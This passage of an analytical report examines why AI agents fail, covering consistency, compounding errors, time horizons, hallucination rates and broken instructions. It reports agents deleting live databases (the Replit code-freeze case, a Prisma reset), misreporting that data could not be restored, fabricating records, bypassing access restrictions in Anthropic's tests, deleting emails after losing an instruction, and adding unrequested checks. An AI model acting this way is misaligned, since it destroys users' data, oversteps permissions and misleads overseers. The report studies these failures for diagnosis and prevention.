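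The newest models also broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and most violations were low or moderate in severity. Over 24 months of releases, safety and calibration clearly improved, while consistency barely changed. Overall reliability, which excludes safety, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, but according to Rabanser and colleagues, better models will solve the consistency problem only if their accuracy is near perfect. The formula supports them. An agent with 99% accuracy can't have a true consistency below 0.96, but at 90% accuracy it could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1. Most agents are not yet accurate enough to guarantee high consistency, so it has to be measured separately.

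The study could overstate or understate how much agents vary in ordinary use. It used one scaffold per benchmark, and another might have produced steadier behavior. Part of the variation on τ-bench may also come from the language model that plays the customer. But Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, and agents in ordinary use often run at higher temperatures, which can make their outputs vary more.

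### Errors that build up over many steps

In the simplest model of a long task, each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes *t* steps without a mistake with probability *p*^*t*. At 99% per step, it completes a five-step refund without a mistake about 95% of the time, a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and a 300-step task about 5% of the time.

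*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the same formula to find the longest task an agent can finish at a given success rate *s*, which is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. For a 50% success rate, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. This result is optimistic, because improving accuracy per step by less than one percentage point makes the longest task ten times longer.

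The formula holds only if the chance of a mistake is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and a single mistake ruins the run. Sinha and colleagues make both assumptions only to simplify, and real agents violate both.

Agents often recover from mistakes. Repairing half its errors would raise the example agent's success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 61%, and repairing nine in ten would raise it to 90%. The replay studies discussed earlier suggest that many mistakes can be repaired. Few of Naagarajan and Streif's failed runs contained an irreversible mistake, and Canale and Soulis's agents sometimes succeeded when restarted partway through a run, without any correction.

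Errors also cluster in particular tasks. Suppose an agent is perfect on half its tasks and has 98% accuracy per step on the other half, perhaps because those involve an unfamiliar tool. Its average accuracy per step is 99%. If every step had that accuracy, the agent would complete 37% of 100-step tasks, but it completes 57%.

However, clustering makes it less effective to have one agent check another's work. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates gives the wrong answer. If two agents each miss 10% of errors, only 1% get past both when their misses are independent, but the full 10% get past when both miss exactly the same errors.

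### Whether mistakes breed more mistakes

An agent's own errors can also make later steps less reliable. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned common five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

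All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half its runs by turn 15. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would not have reached that point until turn 69, so accuracy fell over the course of the runs.

Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation grew longer or because it contained errors. To separate the two, the experiment replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. Because only the earlier answers changed, this counterfactual test shows that errors in those answers made the models more likely to make new ones.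 Larger models were no less susceptible to this effect.

However, the effect disappeared in "thinking" models, which reason before they answer. Thinking also let models complete many more steps in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps of the task, while R1, DeepSeek's thinking model, managed over 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Many agents now use thinking models, so the effect is probably a much smaller problem for them than for the models in the main experiment.

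Even with thinking, an early mistake can still spread. Sinha and colleagues score a step as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total is already wrong. A refund agent with the wrong order number in its history could likewise do every later step correctly and still pay the wrong customer. Better arithmetic or more careful reasoning about the wrong number won't help, so the agent needs to check the number against the database.

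### Half-lives and time horizons

The best-known data on long tasks come from METR, which measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the agent's results on tasks of many lengths. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that first study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 15 minutes.

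Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation, that an agent may have a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one task has a 25% chance of finishing a task twice as long. This is the independent-step model with minutes instead of steps. It predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasonably close to the measured 15 minutes.

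In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord changes his mind and accepts a later analysis of METR's data, which allowed the failure rate to rise or fall during a task and found that it fell for every model. The paper uses a Weibull distribution, in which the chance of surviving to time *t* is exp(−(λ*t*)^*k*). A *k* of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a *k* below 1 means a falling one. The models had *k* values of around 0.6, and humans had 0.37.

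The choice between the two matters little near a 50% success rate but a great deal for anyone who needs high reliability. The table applies both to an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours.

| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

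METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord notes that its 99% horizons are about 20 times longer. He reasonably concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. A company therefore can't tell from a 50% horizon whether an agent can safely do short tasks unsupervised, and would do better to test the agent on those tasks directly.

A falling failure rate could come from mixing easy and hard tasks, even if agents don't get better as they go. The agents that have not failed after the first hour disproportionately have easy tasks, so failures become rarer over time. Ord raised this possibility in his original paper.

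The horizons also don't show that failures on long tasks come from accumulated errors, because long tasks may simply be harder. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the models was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If the failure rate per minute were constant, an agent that succeeds on 95% of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 46% of 30-minute ones. At least in that range, something other than length determines most failures.

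### What the newest horizons imply

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If the failure rate were constant, an agent with a one-hour horizon would have a 50% chance of failing in each hour of human work. With a 27-hour horizon, the chance would be about 2.5%. Errors can still build up, but the newest agents must either make far fewer of them than earlier agents or repair far more.

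The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error is plausible for long tasks. In the January version of its task set, METR (2026) had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. After the correction of a modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, METR (2026) warned in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to the method of analysis.

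Ordinary work may be harder for agents than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal one and 41 times longer than Google's. This suggests that success on tidy, checkable tasks is a poor guide to messier work. It doesn't show that METR measured its tasks wrongly, because the comparison uses extrapolations rather than METR's own measurements.

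METR's latest tests included some work of that kind. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A slip at step 60 could ruin one evaluation, but when every design is useless, poor judgment is a more likely explanation than an accumulation of small errors. Random variation is even less likely, because it should have produced an occasional good design.

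### A perfectly repeatable agent

Suppose a shop makes its refund agent perfectly repeatable. It removes the effect of batch size, fixes the random numbers used to draw tokens, and runs identical requests against identical data. Before the change, the agent behaved like agent A and succeeded 90% of the time on each of 100 different requests. Now each request always produces the same result.

If the shop picked the random numbers arbitrarily, about 90 of the requests will succeed every time and about 10 will fail every time. Agent A, which used to fail occasionally on every request, now behaves like agent B. Its average success rate is still 90%.

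With this change, two customers who send the same request get the same answer, and an engineer can reproduce any failure. But a customer whose request is one of the 10 that fail will get the same failure every time they resend it. If one of the 10 produces an overpayment, anyone who discovers it can collect the money repeatedly. When a reliable check can detect a failed attempt and undo its effects, one retry raises the original agent's success rate from 90% to 99% but leaves the repeatable agent's at 90%.

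Removing random variation leaves the shop's failure rate unchanged, so by the counterfactual test it isn't a cause of that rate. It only affects which runs fail. The cause is whatever gave the agent a 10% chance of a wrong action, such as an ambiguous rule or a poor understanding of the inventory.

Temperature is a partial exception, because setting it to zero makes the agent take the most probable token every time rather than freezing an arbitrary run. Suppose each request depends on a single choice between two tokens. If the right one has a probability of 90%, an agent at temperature zero always chooses it, so random sampling did cause the earlier failures. If the right one has a probability of only 40%, the agent now fails every time instead of 60% of the time. A shop with 80 requests at a 95% chance of success and 20 at 30% would go from an average of 82 successes to 80. Lowering the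 temperature therefore helps an agent where its tendency is right, but can make a bad tendency permanent.

This exception can't explain most of the inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues found, since they had already set the temperature to zero wherever possible. Their paraphrase results also show that making outputs repeatable might not help much in practice. Real customers word the same request in different ways, and each wording could lead to a different fixed result, so the agent would still look random to the shop.

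An investigator can apply the same reasoning by rerunning a failed task ten times from the same starting state. If all ten runs fail, the agent probably lacks a skill, a piece of information or a working tool. If only one or two fail, the investigator can compare them with the successful runs and look for the step where they diverge.

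## Hallucination

An agent that fails a task the same way on every rerun may be hallucinating the same thing each time. It can hallucinate a fact about the world, an interface (such as a software package or a tool argument), or the current state of its environment.

| What the agent gets wrong | Refund example | What usually exposes the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about the world | Telling a customer that the law gives her 60 days to return a bottle | A person who looks up the law |
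| An interface | Calling the refund tool with an order number that doesn't exist | An error message, immediately |
| The state of the environment | Treating a returned bottle as still with the customer | Often nothing, until the harm appears |

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* models an agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent observes only part of its environment's state. For example, a refund agent that looked up an order ten steps ago has to assume that nobody has changed it since. If the assumption is false, the agent may still write a valid command that the tool accepts.

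False facts can also be hard to notice. In *Position*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) discuss a well-known American case in which lawyers filed court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They consider this the simplest type of legal hallucination, and are more concerned about real decisions cited for claims they don't support. A clerk can find out in a minute that a decision doesn't exist, but has to read a real one to see whether it supports the claim. Legal research tools that retrieve documents still make these mistakes, though less often.

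### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess because both training and grading reward it. They begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text, and compare generating true statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true.

Suppose a test contains equal numbers of valid statements and random errors, and we classify a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when it generates statements is at least

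2 × (misclassification rate) − *V*/*E* − *δ*

where *V* is the number of valid statements, *E* is the number of possible errors, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. With birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so *V*/*E* is tiny. If the model misclassifies 15% of birthday statements and *δ* is close to zero, it will get at least about 30% of birthdays wrong when it generates them.

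Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can know one only if it was in the training data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) estimates how often this causes errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays after pretraining.

Neither result makes hallucination inevitable. A model that always answers "I don't know" never states a false birthday, but it imitates its training text badly, so *δ* is large and the bound is uninformative. A company could therefore train a model to admit ignorance after pretraining. The second part of the argument is a proposed explanation of why companies haven't fully done this.

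Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used this kind of grading, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's code changes pass a project's tests.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining, and a deduction of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the deduction is 9 points. A guess with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, so the model should abstain. Similarly, if a wrong refund costs a shop nine times as much as a correct one is worth, an agent should issue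 a refund only when it is more than 90% sure.

The argument that grading rewards guessing fits agents less well than chatbots, because an agent can look things up instead of guessing or abstaining. If a guessed order number has a 5% chance of being right and a lookup raises that to 98%, even the crudest grading rewards the lookup. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucination, but point out that the grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful. Their argument can therefore explain why an agent invents an order number after a failed search, but it is much less convincing when the agent never searched. Premature action of that sort was a cause in about 11% of the breakdowns in Tang and colleagues' coding logs.

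Their definition of an error also depends only on the prompt and the response. But the same command can be harmless on a test database and disastrous on a live one, and the difference may not appear in the text the model has seen. So the theory doesn't cover many of the false beliefs an agent can have about the state of its environment.

### Guessing rates in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses to measure guessing. In the company's current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the "hallucination rate" is wrong answers divided by all responses that aren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. "Guessing rate" is a better name, since the measure leaves out every question the model gets right.

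The highest rate in the table below comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and most of the others come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). Figures marked "about" were calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct | Guessing rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 65–79% | 59% | about 12–21 |
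| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing rate is almost 15 times Argon's, but it gives only about six to ten times as many wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 also has a higher guessing rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers.

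A model can have a low guessing rate without being good. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, and a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. The rate also depends on settings such as reasoning effort. Gemini 4 Carbon guesses 4% of the time at medium effort and 11% at high effort, perhaps because longer reasoning produces more answers that look plausible.

Which model is safest depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses one point, Fable 5.2 scores 67 per 100 questions and Argon scores 46. With the 9-point penalty, Fable 5.2 falls to about −29 and Argon to about 29. Their scores would be equal at a penalty of about three points. This comparison is a little unfair to Fable 5.2, which might have abstained more often if its instructions had included the penalty.

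These results are also relevant to Kalai and colleagues' premise that grading influences how companies train models. Kalai and colleagues support it with an argument about incentives, not an experiment that changes the grading and measures the effect. But a small change in grading can affect which model comes first. In the October version of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave a 10% weight to factual accuracy and 5% to not guessing. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place from Claude Opus 5.5 by 59 points to 58. Its lower guessing rate was worth about two points, so it would probably have come second without the 5% for not guessing.

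However, guessing has also fallen without a general change in how benchmarks are graded. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's guessing rate had dropped from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. Coding benchmarks still mostly grade the finished work and give no credit for admitting failure. Companies can evidently reduce guessing a lot if they want to, so the incentive to guess can't be as strong as the argument suggests.

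### Guessing rates and agent performance

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests what a model remembers. An agent can often look up what it doesn't know, but what it remembers can still affect how well it searches. The paper gives the example of a question about MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that doesn't recognize the abbreviation might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead of "Model Context Protocol" and find nothing useful.

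Models that guess less don't do noticeably better at coding, which suggests that guessing is not a major cause of failure in coding agents. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 62 on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59, although Opus guesses more than four times as often. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than GPT-6 Astra did, but its coding score is the same. The related GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than its predecessor, but Artificial Analysis attributes this mainly to answers that left out key facts about the code, which is closer to the opposite of hallucination.

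In one comparison, however, the guessing rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92% to 51% while their score on a test of business workflows rose from 60% to 69%. But GPT-6 Astra, the model that guessed less, was also better in many other ways, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from less guessing.

This is too little data to rule out a connection, since it covers only a few models, which ran in different scaffolds. Guessing may also matter least in coding, because an agent that guesses wrong about a function usually just gets an error message and tries again. The rates are probably more informative for an agent that advises customers, since no error message appears when it invents a return policy.

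### Invented packages

Researchers have given a lot of attention to software packages that LLMs make up. In a study that Al Hasan and Biswas cite, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 code samples and found more than 205,000 different package names that didn't exist. Users almost never report this problem, though it sounds serious for coding agents. Al Hasan and Biswas reviewed 185 research papers alongside their 547 incidents from GitHub, and the problems researchers focus on are very different from the ones users report.

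| Failure type | Research papers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Invented package | 6 | 1 |
| Invented function in a real package | 4 | 10 |
| Invented file path or other detail of the user's computer | 0 | 1 |
| Forgetting earlier context | 1 | 89 |
| Destructive operation | 0 | 134 |

The difference comes mostly from what happens after the mistake. When a coding agent tries to install a package that doesn't exist, the installation fails at once. The agent reads the error and picks another package, and the user may never know. A model that writes code samples without running them can't correct itself this way. The GitHub study also excluded ordinary bugs that did no operational damage, which would remove most of the invented packages that users did report. So one incident in 547 is good evidence that invented packages rarely do harm, but not that models rarely invent them.

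However, an attacker can register a package under a name that models tend to invent, so that the installation succeeds and runs the attacker's code. This would be rare but could be very severe, so neither the 205,000 names nor the single incident is a good measure of the risk.

The single incident in the third row probably understates the harm from false beliefs about state, because that category covers only details that don't exist, and operations on these tend to fail with an error. In that incident, an agent repeatedly invented the path of a user's home directory and tried to work with files that weren't there. An agent that deletes a real database because it believes nobody needs it would count as a destructive operation instead. Some of the 134 destructive operations and some of the wrong-target incidents in Wang and colleagues' catalogue probably began with such false beliefs, but neither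 study recorded what the agent believed.

### Benchmarks for hallucination in agents

*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) is designed to test agents for hallucinated actions, which it defines as wrong actions that conflict with what the agent has been told, done or observed. For example, an agent hallucinates if it refunds a customer whose record shows she has already received her refund. An agent that reads the record correctly but chooses an unsuitable replacement has made a mistake without hallucinating. The benchmark includes situations in which the environment changes unexpectedly, which is when a belief based on an earlier observation is most likely to be false.

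Its definition is still somewhat too broad for comparing causes. It includes redoing a completed step, which may result from lost context and is sometimes sensible, as it was in many of Kimi K2's successful runs on ITBench.

The strongest test of the consequences is Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, which has agents do 120 legal tasks in 24 practice areas. Artificial Analysis checks every finished document against the task's sources, and a document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets all the other criteria. But if a document with a gap also gets no credit, guessing still has a better expected score than leaving the gap, as Kalai and colleagues would predict.

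DoNews' *Grok 4.7 在 Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 上排名第一*, a short news item from October 2026, reports that Grok 4.7 came first, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The ranking doesn't show how much hallucination matters, because the models also differ in legal skill. The share of documents that fail only because of the hallucination check would be more useful, since it would come close to directly measuring how often hallucination ruins otherwise acceptable work.

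### A live database in place of a disposable one

In July 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 5 wiped the live database of a developer's website in about ten minutes. Antipov (2026) describes the incident in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, an article for the Russian security site SecurityLab based on the developer's Reddit post.

The developer was reworking pages that compared software tools. The developer had connected the agent directly to the site's Supabase database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems in the database's structure and content. The agent used Prisma, a program that manages changes to a database's structure through a series of scripts called migrations. To compare two versions of a structure, Prisma can use a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds from the migrations.

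The agent ran a comparison and gave the live database's address as the address of the shadow database. Prisma emptied it and began to rebuild it from an outdated set of migrations. The reset affected all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared completely because the old migrations didn't include them. A few minutes later, the agent stopped, checked the damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database.

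The site was a personal project, and the developer could restore most of the data from backups and other sources. The same command would have done far more harm if it had deleted a company's only copy of its customer records.

Antipov's headline attributes the loss to the agent confusing the live environment with a test one. The commands fit that explanation, but the agent may instead have known that the database was live and not known that the Prisma commands it ran would empty it. The first error would be a hallucination about the state of the environment, while the second would be misuse of a real tool feature, which Al Hasan and Biswas would classify as API misuse rather than hallucination. The agent may also never have considered whether the database was live.

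The counterfactual test gives the following results for the three suspected causes.

| Change | Would the database have survived? |
|---|---|
| The agent knows that the database is live | Yes if it had mistaken the database for a test one, but not if it had misunderstood Prisma |
| The agent checks the address and the effect of the command first | Very probably |
| The agent's account has no permission to delete tables in the live database | Yes, whatever the agent believed |

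Hallucination is therefore a plausible cause but not an established one. The case for failure to check is stronger, because checking both the address and the command would have exposed either misunderstanding. An agent that confirmed only that it had the right address for the site's database would still have wiped it.

Excess access has the strongest case of the three, because removing it would have prevented the loss under every explanation. The agent probably made the error because it didn't check a false belief, and its permissions then allowed the error to cause the loss. Antipov also puts much of the blame on the access, and recommends separate test databases, read-only access by default and human approval for dangerous commands. Read-only access would have stopped the agent from making the repairs the developer wanted, so a separate test database would have been better here. Human approval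 might not have helped, because the command was called "migrate diff", which sounds like a harmless comparison, and a developer in a hurry could easily have approved it.

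## Neglect of instructions

Agents sometimes cause damage by doing what a user has explicitly forbidden. Broken constraints are the most common complaint about coding agents. An agent can break a rule for several reasons, of which ignoring the instruction is only the most obvious, and a fix that works for one reason can be useless for another.

### One rule broken in five ways

Suppose a rule requires the shop's refund agent to get a manager's approval for refunds above $100, but the agent refunds a customer $140 without it. This is neglect in the strict sense if the rule was clear, applied to this refund and was in the model's context at the time, and no competing habit or goal explains the payment. Four other failures look similar from the outside.

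| What happened | Type of failure | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is in the prompt, and the agent pays without asking | Strict neglect | Repeat the rule just before the payment |
| The rule says only that "large" refunds need approval | Underspecified request | State the amount |
| The scaffold summarized the conversation and left out the rule | Rule lost from the context | Store the rule outside the summary |
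| The agent asks the customer to confirm, as it does for other refunds, and never asks the manager | Default habit | State that the rule replaces the usual step |
| The manager doesn't reply, so the agent makes two payments of $70 | Rule in the way of the goal | Limit the payment tool, or provide another way to finish |

In all five cases the shop has paid $140 without approval, so to tell them apart an investigator needs the prompt the model received and the steps it took. Repeating the rule just before the payment is also a useful test. If violations become much rarer, the agent had probably neglected the rule or lost it, and the saved prompt shows which. A reminder should help less if the rule is vague or the agent is already working around it.

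Real coding sessions contain most of these failures. In the logs that Tang and colleagues studied, one programmer asked "could we paginate?" and the agent built a page that loads more content as the user scrolls. The programmer then had to ask how to get to the next page. The request allowed either design, so the agent broke no rule.

Default habits caused about 5% of the constraint violations in those logs. Some agents refused to call an available model because their knowledge of models was out of date. Others added checks for data that was already validated, although the programmer had asked for minimal code.

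Lost context accounts for 4.3% of all breakdowns in the logs, but this doesn't measure how often scaffolds drop rules. The label covers any conflict with something established earlier in the conversation, whether the agent forgot it or didn't consult it, so some of these cases could be strict neglect. No label covers breaking a rule that stood in the way of the goal, and GPT-5.4, which did the labeling, probably counted many such cases as general failures to follow instructions.

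### Long lists and long conversations

Small chances of failure add up over a long list of rules, as they do over the steps of a long task. An agent that follows each of 100 rules 98% of the time, independently of the others, will follow all of them in only 13% of runs.

Compliance with each individual rule can fall too. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a business report that included a long list of required words. With 500 words on the list, even the best model included only 68% of them. Those models are more than a year old, and including a word is much simpler than getting approval for a payment, so the 68% figure is weak evidence about agents in late 2026.

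Models can also fail when instructions arrive gradually. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete task descriptions into pieces and revealed them over several turns. Average performance on six kinds of task fell by 39%, mostly because the results became less reliable. The models often made assumptions early, attempted a full solution too soon and then relied on it too much. They guessed before the relevant instruction arrived and failed to revise the guess afterwards, which isn't quite the same as neglecting an instruction.

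Tang and colleagues' logs, which run into 2026, don't clearly show whether agents violate constraints more often as conversations get longer. Terminal sessions have a median of five user messages, compared with three in editors, and the longest 5% have at least 59 messages, compared with 25. Constraint violations make up a larger share of breakdowns in terminals, but terminals have far fewer breakdowns per message. Multiplying that share by the breakdown rate gives roughly 2.5 violations per 100 messages in terminals and 4.3 in editors. This comparison can't isolate the effect of length, since the agents and tasks also differ, and one terminal message can set off much more work.

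Wang and colleagues, who compiled the catalogue of 253 agent incidents, ran an experiment that gives better evidence on whether models forget earlier text. They rebuilt many of the incidents as simulations and ran five models in them, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They took 208 sessions that had ended in harm, cut each one just before the first harmful step, and had the same model choose that step again five times. In some repeats they added a warning to the first tool output, and in others to the last.

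The early warning at least halved the harm in 72 sessions and the late one in 59. The late warning worked where the early one failed in only six sessions. If these models tended to forget what they had read at the start, the late warning should have done clearly better. But the typical session lasted only 3 to 12 turns, so the result may not hold for an agent that works for hours. A warning also isn't exactly the same as a rule.

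An agent can lose a rule more directly when it summarizes its context. In 2026, a safety director at Meta had an assistant built on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, work through her long inbox. She had told it only to suggest deletions. According to Wang and colleagues, who rely on a news story, the assistant lost that instruction when it compacted its context, and it deleted more than 200 emails.

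If this account is right, the case isn't strict neglect. The counterfactual test would be to rerun the job with the instruction restored after compaction. The risk increases with job length, because each summary is another chance to drop the rule. A scaffold can prevent this by storing standing rules separately and adding them to every prompt.

Rules may also fail to carry over from one session to the next. In Tang and colleagues' logs, 51.9% of sessions that followed a session with a breakdown had one too, compared with 33.6% of other sessions. This may be because a correction made in one session isn't in the next session's prompt. But some projects are harder than others, and some programmers complain more, which would produce the same pattern.

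### Rules in the way of the goal

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude got around restrictions to finish a task, such as to reach data that required a token or a fee. Claude can't simply have overlooked these restrictions, since it took extra steps to get past them. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact, but Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

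Adding a rule may not help much when an agent is stuck. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, 50 of 100 agents couldn't finish their task because a key they needed had gone to another agent. The prompt forbade messaging other workers, but 39 of the 50 still posted on a shared message board. Across all the runs, none of the 233 agents that had a key opened the board, so agents seem to have broken the rule only when they were stuck. The experiment can't show whether the stuck agents considered the rule and broke it anyway, or whether it had no influence on them.

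### The Replit deletion

In the best-known case of a broken instruction, an agent violated a code freeze in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, whose agent writes and runs code from plain-English requests. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) reconstructs the events from Lemkin's posts, and other reports add some details.

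1. Lemkin told the agent repeatedly not to change anything without permission. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was under a "code and action freeze", and SFist (2025) mentions a directive to show all proposed changes before making them.
2. During the freeze, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin reported the loss on July 18, and Replit's CEO confirmed it.
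3. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had "panicked" and disregarded the directive.
4. The agent also told him that it couldn't restore the database. But The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that includes database changes, and on July 19 Lemkin found that the rollback worked.
5. On July 20, Lemkin posted that there was no way to enforce a code freeze in an app like Replit. Seconds later, by his account, the agent broke the freeze again.

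Lemkin also complained that he had told the agent something eleven times in capital letters. His complaint seems to be about made-up data rather than the freeze, because the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

The freeze was a clear instruction, but it is uncertain whether violating it was strict neglect. The agent could quote the directive afterwards, which suggests the text was still stored somewhere, but it may not have been in the model's prompt when the agent ran the commands. Wang and colleagues also describe the task as seeming to need a database change, so the freeze may have conflicted with the goal. The agent's later statement that it panicked doesn't settle the question.

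Wang and colleagues came closest to a counterfactual test by rebuilding the incident. Their agent works under a code freeze when a user reports a broken search function. According to the project's documentation, the test and live versions share one database. The test suite recreates a table in that database, so an agent that runs the tests to check its fix deletes 1,206 live records. A matched control has the same freeze and task, but its tests use a temporary database.

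The five models wiped the live records in about half of their sessions, while all 15 control sessions kept them. This is good evidence that the shared database can make an ordinary action disastrous. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of neglect, because the freeze applied in both conditions. Wang and colleagues also had to reconstruct part of the incident without Replit's logs, so the original agent may have run different commands.

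However, the freeze did stop some agents. Wang and colleagues ran the same incident three times each in two commercial products, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both asked for permission, and neither deleted anything. So a model that follows the freeze can prevent the loss even with a shared database, although this is very little evidence.

Wang and colleagues also tried to prevent harm in several of their rebuilt incidents by changing one thing at a time.

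| Change | Sessions with harm, from the best to the worst of five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| Irrelevant note after each tool output | 83–98% |
| Rule repeated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| Note that states the hazard | 58–82% |
| Note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2.5–62% |

The rates are high because each model ran only the incidents in which it had usually caused harm before. The row for the repeated rule covers only incidents that had a rule. Repeating the rule still helped much less than explaining what would happen, which in the Replit case was that the tests would delete the live database.

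This suggests that many of the agents didn't connect the rule with the action. Running tests doesn't sound like a change to a live system, so an agent could have "change nothing" in its context and still run them. In 164 harmful sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent never named the hazard before acting, although in 64 of them an earlier tool output had shown it. When an agent doesn't see that a rule applies, information about the action helps more than repeating the rule.

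Both the broken freeze and the shared database pass the counterfactual test for the original deletion, because either obeying the freeze or using a separate database would have saved the data. They differ in how reliably anyone can fix them. Lemkin had already repeated his instruction many times, and the experiments suggest that another reminder would probably have failed. Software that enforced his rule would have been much more reliable. In 135 sessions where Wang and colleagues' software asked a simulated user to confirm important actions, the five models caused no harm.

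### Why broken rules lead one record and barely appear in another

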